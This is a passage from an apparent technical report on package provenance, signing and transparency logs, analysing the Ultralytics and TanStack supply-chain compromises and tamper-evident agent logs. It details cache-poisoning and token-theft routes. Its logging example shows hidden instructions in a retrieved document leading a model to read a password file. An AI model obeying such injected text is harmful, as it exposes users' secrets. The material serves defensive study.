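The workflow also generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore's certificate authority checks GitHub's signature on the token, then issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token and expires after about ten minutes. The workflow discards the private key after signing, so nobody has to store a key that an attacker could steal later.

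In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes the identity in these certificates as the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag. If a project borrows a workflow from another repository, the identity field contains that repository's name, and a separate field records where the source code came from.

Next the workflow writes a short statement in the in-toto format and signs it with the private key. PyPI requires the statement to contain exactly one file name and that file's SHA-256 hash. Including the name stops an attacker from passing off a genuine but outdated file as a newer version.

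PyPI accepts two types of attestation. According to Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a "PyPI Publish" attestation identifies the PyPI-registered workflow that uploaded the file. An SLSA provenance attestation also describes how the workflow built the file. The official publishing tool for GitHub has created attestations by default since version 1.11.0, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024).

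The workflow then submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns the entry's position in the log, a timestamp and a proof that the log contains the entry. The timestamp matters because the certificate expires long before most people install the package. Without a recorded time, an attacker who obtained the private key could sign a file months later and claim to have signed it during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid.

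Finally, the workflow uploads the wheel and its attestation. PyPI must check every attestation and reject the upload if any check fails. PyPI offers the attestation alongside the wheel so that users can repeat the checks. Woodruff and colleagues estimate that a typical attestation is 5.3 kilobytes.

| Check | What it shows if it passes | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The file's name and hash match the statement | This is the exact file that the workflow signed for | SHA-256 |
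| The signature matches the certificate's public key | Whoever held the private key signed this statement | The signature method |
| The certificate comes from Sigstore and contains the expected identity | A run of that workflow, in that repository, requested the certificate | GitHub and Sigstore's certificate authority |
| The log entry's time falls within the certificate's lifetime | The signature existed before the certificate expired | The log and its clock |

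Woodruff and colleagues make the first three checks compulsory for a verifier and leave the log check to each verifier's own policy.

### Knowing which identity to expect

Sigstore issues a certificate to any GitHub workflow that requests one, including a workflow in an attacker's repository. A valid attestation therefore shows only that some workflow signed the file, and the user has to know which workflow should have signed it. ONNX, which makes a widely used format and library for exchanging models, has users type the expected repository into the command that checks its releases.

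A user who asks PyPI for the expected identity has to trust PyPI. Woodruff and colleagues write that the standard neither increases nor decreases trust in the registry, because a dishonest registry could alter or omit attestations. PyPI (2024) argues that the log does help against a compromise of PyPI itself. Which view is right depends on whether the user already knows the expected identity. Someone who knows that packaging comes from pypa/packaging could detect a substitute, because an attacker who controlled PyPI still couldn't get a certificate in that repository's name. Someone installing the library for the first time might accept whatever identity PyPI showed.

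### The mathematics of the log

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets people check a log without downloading it. Suppose the log has eight entries. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two hashes end to end. The log first hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2) and h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), and continues until one hash is left:

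- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The log signs the root and the number of entries together to produce a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that entry 3 is there, the log supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get h3, then hashes the result with h4, h12 and h5678 in turn to get h34, h1234 and finally a root hash. If that root matches the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. Faking a proof would require finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

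Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover, so a log with n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. For 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 33.5 megabytes. A log 1,024 times larger needs ten more hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a verifier saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier first rebuilds the old root, H(h1234 ‖ h56), and compares it with the saved copy. It then uses the same hashes and h78 to compute H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)), which must match the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 after the checkpoint, the new tree would contain a different h1234, and no single value of h1234 could produce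 both roots. The size of these proofs also grows with log2(n).

The proof is useful only if somebody kept an old checkpoint. A dishonest operator could also maintain two versions of the log and show one to the victim and the other to everyone else. To detect this, independent "witnesses" can compare checkpoints over time and add their own signatures. The PEP 740 format has a field for these signatures but allows it to be empty.

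A transparency log accepts any release with a valid signature, including a malicious one. It helps maintainers mainly by letting them watch for entries under their own workflow's identity and investigate any they didn't expect.

### How trusted publishing differs from provenance

In trusted publishing, the maintainer tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish a project. At release time, the workflow sends PyPI an OIDC token. PyPI checks the identity in the token against the registered one and returns an upload key that expires within minutes, according to bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* (2026).

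Trusted publishing therefore controls who may upload a file, while provenance gives other people evidence they can check afterwards. On PyPI the two are closely linked, because the identity that signs an attestation is expected to match the project's trusted publisher, according to PyPI's *Attestation internals*. On other registries, a project can have one without the other. The Rust registry crates.io records the repository, run and commit of an upload made through trusted publishing, but it has no signed attestation for users to check. On npm, a workflow can attach provenance while still logging in with a stored token, and anyone who steals that token could use it to publish without provenance.

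Registering a trusted publisher doesn't cancel a project's old tokens, so maintainers also have to revoke them. The Ultralytics attackers used an unrevoked token, as the next section describes. Crates.io has a setting that refuses uploads made with tokens.

### What the SLSA Build Levels require

SLSA, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades provenance by how hard it would be to forge.

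Build Level 1 requires a project to build its releases consistently and to publish provenance that identifies the builder, the process and the main inputs. The provenance doesn't need a signature. It helps people trace a faulty release, but an attacker could easily forge it.

For Build Level 2, a hosted service such as GitHub Actions has to run the build and then generate and sign the provenance itself. A maintainer can no longer build on a laptop and fill in the details by hand, and anyone who alters the file after the build can't produce matching provenance.

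Build Level 3 is meant to protect the build from tampering while it runs. The build service has to prevent one run from influencing another and keep the signing secrets away from the steps that the project's developers define. A workflow that builds and signs in the same job doesn't normally meet the second requirement, because any step in that job, including a compromised build tool, can request the identity token and sign a different file. Developers can meet it by moving the build and the signing into a shared workflow that their own steps can't change.

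The SLSA specification doesn't require source code review, even at Level 3. A PyPI Publish attestation isn't SLSA provenance, so it doesn't place a release at any of these levels. According to bernat.tech, tools for uploading both types of attestation to PyPI were still maturing as of March 2026.

### Signing model files

A model is usually a directory of large files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, in which the publisher signs the hashes of those files using either a short-lived Sigstore certificate or an ordinary stored key. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but operators still have to configure their servers to check the signature when downloading a model.

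A signature matters more for model weights than for most software, because outsiders have no other way to check where the weights came from. They can sometimes rebuild open-source software from its source code and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites tests in which over 96% of Debian packages came out identical when rebuilt. Almost nobody can do that with a large model, because the training data is usually private, a second training run would be extremely expensive, and small variations in parallel calculations can change the resulting weights. A signature shows that the weights are the ones the publisher released, but not what data the publisher used or whether the model has a backdoor.

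The signature also has to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the publisher signs only the weights, because templates and metadata files can change after signing. Signing the whole bundle and checking it before each use prevents the attack.

Checking a one-terabyte model takes almost 17 minutes on a processor that hashes one gigabyte a second. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as impractical at every stage of a model's life and proposes hashing on graphics processors instead. But the wait is minor for an operator who downloads a model once and keeps it for months.

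### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people who run models on their own computers download a quantised copy instead of the file that the original publisher signed. Quantising stores each weight in less space, for example 4 bits instead of 16. Someone else often makes the copy, and the original signature doesn't cover it. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature would be equally valid if the copy contained a backdoor.

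Quantisation, unlike training, takes little enough compute that outsiders could check a copy by making their own and comparing the bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, although 19 named the release of the quantisation software.

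The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The compiler setting affects how the processor rounds numbers during quantisation, which can change the stored weights. One choice of setting gave identical files on every platform tested, with a quality loss of 0.06% on a standard measure, so the missing checks are mostly a record-keeping problem. However, reproducing a file does not show whether the original model is malicious.

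### How many releases have attestations

Published adoption figures for 2026 range from about 2% to just over 50%, mainly because the sources counted different things.

| What the source counted | Share with attestations or provenance |
|---|---|
| Latest release of packages in four registries, May 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 | 51.4% |
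| Random npm packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 | 25.9% |
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the first row, covered npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems and included abandoned projects. It also counted crates.io's trusted publishing records, which aren't signed attestations. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. The last figure, from PyPI (2025), counts uploads, so projects that publish daily weigh heavily in it. PyPI also reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025.

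bernat.tech gives a much higher figure, more than 132,360 PyPI packages with attestations in March 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the others, since the number would be more than twice PyPI's count of projects on trusted publishing, which PyPI attestations depend on. If 6.6% of PyPI's roughly 743,000 packages had attestations, the total would be about 49,000. The higher figure may count files or releases instead of packages.

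A package chosen at random is therefore unlikely to have an attestation, but popular, active projects are much more likely to have one. No comparable 2026 figure exists for models. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%.

### Whether installers check by default

Mainstream installers don't require provenance by default. PEP 740 makes no recommendation on whether installers such as pip should check attestations, and ONNX's instructions for checking its releases start with installing a separate program. PyPI checks at upload that an attestation is valid, but it also accepts releases without one.

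Python's standard lock file, pylock.toml, can record each file's publisher. snarky.ca recommends checking this record whenever a lock file changes, because a publisher that disappears from it may be a sign of an attack. This check wouldn't have helped LiteLLM's users in March, because the project had no earlier attestations to compare with.

*Are we attested yet?* explains that npm users can check signatures by running a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. Since November 2025, the alternative installer pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn it on.

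Turning such checks on for everyone would block legitimate software. With pnpm's setting on, Santos-Grueiro couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, or of 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Of the 16 popular packages, 14 failed because of a single old security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

Checking for a changed identity also causes false alarms if the comparison is too strict. Among packages with at least two signed releases, 75.8% triggered an alert when the whole identity had to stay the same, largely because the identity includes the branch or tag, and a tag usually changes with every version. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%.

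### What an investigator can learn from the records

For a release with provenance, an investigator can identify the repository, workflow and commit that started the build, and the log gives the time of signing. Finding the exact source code can still take more work, because some release workflows change the version number or generate files before building. Solarin and colleagues note that the recorded commit is the one that triggered the workflow, which isn't always the one that produced the package.

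The records don't show whether the workflow was compromised. An attacker who can change the workflow file can get a genuine OIDC token and use it to get a genuine certificate and log entry. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

Independent rebuilding can detect malware that a workflow added during the build, because the rebuilt package won't contain it. But many packages without malware also fail to match their rebuilds. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages that lacked provenance. Of the rebuilds that finished, the share that matched the published package ranged from 52.9% on npm to 87.4% on crates.io, even after they ignored differences in non-executable files. Packages with provenance did better, but mostly because their developers had tidier build practices. Using the recorded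 provenance instead of guessing the commit raised the share of verified packages by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Rebuilding also can't expose malicious code that is already in the source. If an attacker uses a maintainer's account to add malware to the repository, an uncompromised workflow will build and sign it, and an independent rebuild will match the result.

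## What provenance records showed in the Ultralytics and TanStack compromises

In December 2024, a few weeks after PyPI began accepting attestations, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for recognising objects in images. PyPI's staff used the attestations to work out how the attackers got in. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of JavaScript libraries from TanStack, all with valid provenance. The malware then spread to packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, which make software for building LLM applications.

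### Ultralytics: a poisoned build and a leftover token

The malicious Ultralytics versions were 8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. Investigators first had to find out who or what had uploaded them, because a stolen upload token and a compromised build pipeline need different fixes.

Ultralytics used trusted publishing and the official publishing tool, so its releases came with attestations. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attestations and Sigstore's log showed that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the project's own GitHub workflow. Someone with only a stolen PyPI token could not have produced those records, so the malicious code was either in the source repository or added during the build.

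The attestations couldn't show which. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded packages and other files for reuse in later runs. The source code was clean, but the build mixed in files that the attacker had altered.

According to the software security company Socket, the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner, about 36 hours after the first releases. These versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. PyPI concluded that the attacker had used an unrevoked API token, possibly one left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. The GitHub workflow could still read the token.

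The missing attestations were informative only because Ultralytics' releases normally had them. The maintainers could have prevented the second pair of malicious releases by revoking every stored secret after the first pair, as PyPI now advises. Stored publishing tokens are still common. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes attackers who altered many projects' workflows to steal their stored PyPI tokens. The attackers got some tokens but don't seem to have used them on PyPI, which has since invalidated them.

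### What took further work on Ultralytics

An attestation doesn't describe how an attacker got into a workflow, so investigators had to reconstruct that from other evidence. daily.dev's *Prevent Ultralytics-Style CI/CD Security Attacks with Network Security Controls* names two faults: a build step pasted text from outsiders into a shell command, and a workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which gives code from outsiders access to the main project's environment.

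GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* describes the attacker's script, a copy of which was recovered from public GitHub data. The script searched the build machine's memory for an access token and the cache server's address, then sent both to a temporary web address. It was copied from security researcher Adnan Khan's published demonstration of cache poisoning. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, one of the designers of PyPI's attestations, had predicted this before the script was recovered.

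Because of the records, the investigators did not have to look for a stolen token to explain versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, or examine the workflow in detail to explain 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. Finding the cache still required people who knew the technique and someone who had kept the deleted files.

### How attackers reached TanStack's releases

TanStack had followed most of the usual security advice. In *Shai-Hulud compromises the @tanstack ecosystem*, an analysis for Endor Labs, Kennedy (2026) notes that all TanStack maintainers used two-factor authentication and that the project had replaced stored npm tokens with trusted publishing. Every release had signed provenance. On 11 May 2026, the attackers got past these protections by combining three weaknesses described in TanStack's *Postmortem*.

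The first weakness was a workflow that ran outsiders' code. Anyone on GitHub can copy a project (a "fork") and propose a change to it (a "pull request"). One of TanStack's workflows built the code in each pull request to measure how it affected the size of the finished library. Like Ultralytics' workflow, it used the pull_request_target trigger, so it ran in the main project's environment and started without a maintainer's approval. The project's ordinary tests used a safer trigger and did not run, because no maintainer approved them.

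TanStack's developers had seen some of this risk and given the measuring job read-only permissions. But those permissions don't cover the build cache, which GitHub let workflows in the same project share. The attacker opened a pull request at 10:49 UTC, and at 11:29 the measuring job saved 1.1 gigabytes of poisoned packages to the cache. The attacker had prepared them to match the name the release workflow would look for, which anyone can calculate because it comes from a hash of the project's public lock file. Two minutes later the attacker rewrote the pull request so that it appeared to change nothing, closed it and deleted the branch.

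Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's programs ran during the build. The workflow had permission to request an OIDC token, as trusted publishing requires, and the malware read that token from the build machine's memory. Between 19:20 and 19:26 it used the token to upload two malicious versions of each of 42 packages directly to npm, without stealing an npm token.

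TanStack says that each weakness was necessary and none was enough alone, and it emphasizes that the attacker invented little. Attackers had used the same memory-reading script in March 2025 against tj-actions/changed-files, a popular GitHub build step, and the copy used against TanStack still had the comment crediting its author. The Ultralytics attacker had also read a build machine's memory, but apparently to get write access to the cache. The TanStack attacker used the cache first, then read memory to get permission to publish.

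### Why an expected-builder check would have passed

Checking provenance for the expected builder, repository and workflow catches a package signed by an attacker's own workflow, but it would not have caught the malicious TanStack packages. According to the SLSA project, which maintains the specification for build provenance, their provenance listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository and release.yml on the main branch as the workflow. Genuine releases had the same details.

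These details were also all true. The release workflow ran on the main branch after a maintainer's merge, and the attacker's code published from inside it. A stricter user might have traced the provenance back to the source commit, but would have found the maintainer's harmless fix.

Rebuilding the package from that commit on a separate machine would have produced a different result, because the published copy contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that the source did not. SLSA recommends independent rebuilding partly because a rebuilder doesn't share the original project's cache. But as the previous section explained, many harmless npm packages also fail to match their rebuilds. An unexplained file of that size would stand out more than the usual differences, but someone would have to check the result.

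The provenance was about as useful to investigators as it had been for Ultralytics. It made a stolen npm token unlikely and pointed to the release workflow, which left the source or the build to investigate. TanStack identified the cache route by 21:30, a little over two hours after the first malicious release, and reconstructed the timeline mainly from GitHub's and npm's timestamps.

By then, the attacker had repeatedly overwritten the pull request, and TanStack didn't know what its first version contained. The author names on the attacker's commits didn't help either, because Git lets people enter any name. One commit listed its author as "claude", with an address that looked like an official GitHub one.

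### Different accounts of the route

Kennedy gives another explanation of how the attacker got the publishing token, in which the attacker used a second fork and added an "orphaned" commit, one with no connection to the project's history. GitHub stores the commits of a project and its forks together, so people can fetch such a commit through the main project's address even though no maintainer accepted it. Kennedy says this commit started a workflow run in TanStack's project, and the run could get a token because TanStack trusted the whole repository instead of one workflow on one branch.

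The two accounts imply different fixes. Kennedy advises projects to limit trusted publishing to a named workflow on a protected branch. This is sensible in general, but if TanStack's account is right, it would not have stopped this attack, because the token came from the release workflow on the main branch.

The provenance records favour TanStack's account. The malicious packages' provenance names main, whereas a run started by an orphaned commit should have carried some other reference, because such a commit isn't on the main branch. The timing also fits, since both batches appeared during release runs that began after maintainers' merges. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* describes the same route as TanStack, but this is weak support because the description was probably based on TanStack's own findings.

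The orphaned commit existed, but the attacker used it to deliver the malware to victims. Each malicious package listed an optional dependency that pointed to the commit, and npm fetched it and ran its script during installation. ThreatLocker, a security company, also treats the commit as the place where the attacker staged the payload. Kennedy attributes the other explanation to Tanner Linsley, the TanStack maintainer who wrote the postmortem, so Linsley may have given it in the first hours, before the team had found the cache route. Endor Labs last updated the article on 13 May and left that explanation unchanged.

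SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* gives the same account of the cache as TanStack but adds that the attacker stole a GitHub access token and published the packages with it. It is doubtful that the attacker published with that token, because npm accepted the releases based on the workflow's identity, and by SafeDep's timeline the attacker posted the stolen token on GitHub at 19:50, 24 minutes after the last malicious release. The attacker may well have taken both the access token and the workflow's identity token. SafeDep's timeline also shows the attacker preparing a branch shortly after midnight and deleting it at 01:05, about ten hours before the pull request in TanStack's account, so the attack was probably the second attempt.

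### Whether the attack defeated SLSA Level 3

Several reports describe the attack as a failure of SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. ThreatLocker writes that the malicious versions had valid Level 3 provenance, and Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) calls this the first documented case of malicious packages with Level 3 provenance. The SLSA project accepts that the attestations were cryptographically valid but says that npm's built-in provenance meets only Build Level 2.

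The mistake is easy to make, because a provenance record doesn't state its own level. The reader has to know what the build service guarantees. The dispute turns on Level 3's isolation rules, and SLSA lists three that TanStack's build didn't meet:

- One build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the secrets that sign its provenance.
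- One build must not be able to affect the environment of a later one.

SLSA concludes that a service meeting Level 3 would have blocked the cache poisoning. This is plainly right by the wording of the specification, and the reports that cite Level 3 are wrong. But the conclusion is slightly convenient, because under this definition any attack that crosses from one build to another proves that the service wasn't Level 3.

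If TanStack had used the kind of shared signing workflow described in the previous section, which SLSA calls GitHub's current path to Level 3, the malware couldn't have taken the token from memory. But if the project's build steps had still restored the shared cache, the malware could have altered the package during the build, and the shared workflow would have signed the result. The rule about caches therefore matters as much as the rule about signing keys. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that GitHub has since made the cache read-only for workflows that untrusted people can trigger, which closes the route the attacker used.

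Level 3 also protects only users who require it. A user who refused everything below Level 3 in May 2026 would have avoided the malicious TanStack packages, but would have had to refuse the genuine ones too. The SLSA project acknowledges that TanStack's unsafe trigger is outside the specification's scope. An attacker could have used the same trigger to steal other credentials, whatever the build level.

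Semgrep's description of the TanStack compromise as a "first" is also doubtful unless it is limited to a specific SLSA level. Kennedy reports that malicious npm packages from the software company SAP had valid provenance two weeks before TanStack's did. Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations in 2024, although PyPI's publishing attestations are a different type from SLSA provenance.

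### What the failed workflow runs could have revealed

Both release runs that published malware failed. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but new packages still appeared on npm.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Release run started | 19:15:44 | 19:16:22 |
| npm received the malicious versions | 19:20:39 | 19:26:14 |
| Run ended in failure | 19:20:47 | 19:26:20 |

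A program that compared npm's new versions with the results of TanStack's workflow runs could have raised an alarm at 19:20:47 UTC on 11 May, eight seconds after the first batch and more than five minutes before the second. That is too little time for most people to react, but enough for a program to suspend publishing automatically. Ordinary tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run succeeded.

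SLSA estimates that such an alert could have cut the exposure by hours, which seems optimistic. An alarm at 19:20 would have come only about half an hour before an outside researcher posted a full analysis at about 19:50. (According to TanStack's summary, researchers detected the attack within 20 minutes, but its own timeline shows a gap of 24 minutes after the second batch and almost 30 after the first.) Most of the later delay came from removing the packages. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, and nearly all of these had dependents. TanStack could mark them as deprecated, but people could still install them until npm's staff deleted them.

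Half an hour still matters for libraries this popular. The alert would be more precise if it fired when a new version appeared although the publishing step hadn't run. A release run can also fail after publishing correctly, for example because a later step couldn't post an announcement. TanStack proposes a similar check for releases that come from unexpected steps in a workflow. A notice of every new version would have been less useful that evening, because the maintainers had just merged two changes and were expecting a release.

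The alert would also miss a more careful attacker. TanStack says it was lucky that the malware broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the run would have succeeded, the normal publishing step would have run, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. SLSA also concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted workflow could avoid detection.

### How the malware spread

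The malware in TanStack's packages was a worm that copied itself from one victim to the next. When somebody installed an affected package, it collected cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens and SSH keys. Then, like the npm worm that followed the Trivy breach in March, it republished the victim's other packages with itself inside. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, with about 400 malicious versions, most of them published within five hours. Counts differ a little between companies. SafeDep found 65 affected packages from the automation company UiPath, and Semgrep found 57.

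The worm also wrote files into its victims' code repositories. These made the editor VS Code or the coding agent Claude Code run the malware when a developer opened the project, so it could spread to people who had not installed any package. Semgrep warns that on some machines the worm left a small program that tested a stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and deleted the user's files if the token stopped working. Victims of this variant had to remove that program before they revoked the token, although the usual advice is to revoke credentials as fast as possible.

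Semgrep and SafeDep found messages signed by TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, on a server used in the campaign. Kennedy is more cautious about who was responsible and does not rule out that someone borrowed the name of an earlier worm.

### Which of the AI packages had attestations

Kennedy describes the worm submitting an attestation to Sigstore's log for the packages it republished, which gave them a valid badge. However, the evidence on Mistral AI and Guardrails AI suggests that not every package the worm compromised carried valid provenance.

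According to Semgrep, the worm had two ways of spreading on npm. If it was running inside a build workflow that could request an identity token, it published under that workflow's identity, adding the hidden optional dependency and raising the version number by three. If it had only an npm token, it added an installation script called setup.mjs and raised the version number by one. Only the first method could produce npm provenance.

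The version numbers of the malicious packages fit this description well. TanStack's react-router went from the genuine 1.169.2 to 1.169.5. Mistral's JavaScript library went from the genuine 2.2.1 to 2.2.2, 2.2.3 and 2.2.4, and SafeDep found the setup.mjs script in it. Mistral's npm packages were therefore probably published with a stolen token and without provenance from Mistral's build system. Mistral (2026) also reports that it found an affected developer's device, which is where an npm token might be kept. These copies did no damage because the script looked for a file by the name used in TanStack's attack, and Mistral's packages didn't contain one.

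The Python package was more dangerous. On Linux, importing mistralai 2.4.6 downloaded a program called transformers.pyz from the attacker's server and ran it in the background. The name was presumably chosen to look like Hugging Face's Transformers library. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for this version, and that the upload bypassed the project's usual trusted publishing. This closely resembles Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI expects an attestation to match a project's trusted publisher, so 2.4.6 almost certainly had none. SafeDep couldn't check because PyPI quarantined the project before SafeDep could read the release's metadata.

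Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker got permission to upload to Mistral's PyPI project. SafeDep says the npm malware didn't look for PyPI credentials, but Semgrep lists the file where PyPI tokens are often kept among the malware's targets. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, and its advisory doesn't settle the question.

Guardrails AI makes a framework that checks the output of language models, for example for correct format or unsafe content. The attacker's only change in version 0.10.1 was to add about 15 lines to the file that Python runs on import. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, citing the project's advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. The attacker used the token to start workflows that exposed deployment secrets in several of the organisation's repositories, then used those secrets to upload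 the package. SafeDep reports that the project's release workflow didn't run, so this version probably had no attestation either. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* puts the upload at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May and says that researchers found the malware within about two hours.

| Malicious release | Likely route | Valid provenance or attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 84 versions of TanStack's npm packages | identity token from the project's release workflow | yes |
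| Nine versions of Mistral's npm packages | stolen npm token | probably not |
| mistralai 2.4.6 on PyPI | unknown credential, outside the release workflow | almost certainly not |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 on PyPI | deployment secrets exposed through GitHub workflows | probably not |

Comparing publishers between versions, as the previous section described, could have exposed the last three if the projects' earlier releases had attestations. Provenance checks can sometimes catch attacks like those on the AI packages, but they could not catch TanStack's malicious versions, the most visible part of the campaign, because the publisher had not changed.

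Provenance covers how a package was published, not what happened on the machines that installed it. Investigating those machines can take weeks, as Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* shows. The attack reached the company, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May. The security firm Mandiant began searching the company's logs on 1 June and eventually reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. That conclusion depended on the logs Grafana Labs had kept of its own systems.

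## Tamper-evident logs of a running application

Logs like the ones Mandiant searched are useful only if nobody has altered them, and an attacker who controls a server can often edit the logs stored on it. Provenance doesn't prevent this, because attackers can exploit a genuine release, as they did with Langflow. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

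### A chain of hashes

The logging program stores each entry with a hash computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. In the notation used earlier for transparency logs, h3 = H(h2 ‖ entry 3). For the first entry, the program uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros, in place of the previous hash.

Suppose an agent's log has four entries:

1. A user asks for a summary of a supplier's document.
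2. The application retrieves the document, which contains hidden instructions.
3. The model calls the tool read_file with the path /srv/app/.env, a file of passwords.
4. The model sends its reply.

An attacker later changes the path in entry 3 to /srv/app/help.txt. To check an entry, an auditor hashes it together with the previous entry's stored hash and compares the result with the entry's own stored hash. The table shows what the auditor finds as the attacker repairs more of the chain.

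| Check | Only entry 3 altered | h3 replaced too | h3 and h4 replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | match | match | match |
| Entry 2 | match | match | match |
| Entry 3 | no match | match | match |
| Entry 4 | match | no match | match |
| Last hash against an outside copy of h4 | same | same | different |

Replacing h3 repairs entry 3 but breaks entry 4, because the program computed h4 from the old h3. Replacing h4 as well makes the chain consistent again. The attacker doesn't need a key for this, because anyone can compute the hashes. Deleting entry 4 from the end of the log is even easier, since the other three entries still match.

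### Copies on another machine

If the server had already sent h4 to another machine, the auditor would see that the rewritten chain ends in a different hash. This practice, called external anchoring, needs little space because the newest hash covers every entry before it and is only 32 bytes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets operators fetch the newest hash and put it in a transparency log or write-once storage.

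*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. A plain hash chain exposed an edited entry at nine positions but missed an edit to the last entry, because no entry follows it. However, the simulated attacker didn't recompute the later hashes, as a competent one would. The paper's test of a complete alternative history is a better guide. No configuration detected that attack without outside copies, but with them it was detected all ten times.

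One group of researchers anchored their log on a public blockchain. With one copy per 100 events, they estimate that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most companies don't need this, and the researchers accept that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for an internal audit. A blockchain is more useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on whose records to trust. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator alone keeps the log.

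### Keys that the server erases

Signing the hashes also prevents forgery, unless the signing key is on the server when the attacker takes over. Schneier and Kelsey solved much of this problem in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) by changing the key after every entry, which makes the log "forward-secure".

The server and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. For each entry, the server uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 4 finds the key for entry 5 but can't recover the key for entry 3. The attacker could rewrite entry 3 and recompute the hashes, but couldn't produce the matching codes. The trusted machine still has the first key,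 so it can derive all the others and check every entry.

To close a log, the server writes a final entry and erases its key. An attacker who deletes entry 4 can't add a valid closing entry after entry 3, because that would require the key for entry 4. The shortened log therefore looks incomplete when it reaches the trusted machine. The method reveals deletion but can't prevent it or restore the deleted entries.

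An attacker may also break in before the server has protected the latest entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) explains that common Linux logging programs queue events before saving them, and that attackers can alter the queue. The paper's system, Nitro, computes the authentication code inside the kernel as each event happens. It also lost almost no events under heavy load, while the other loggers tested lost between 31% and 98%.

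### Tree-based logs

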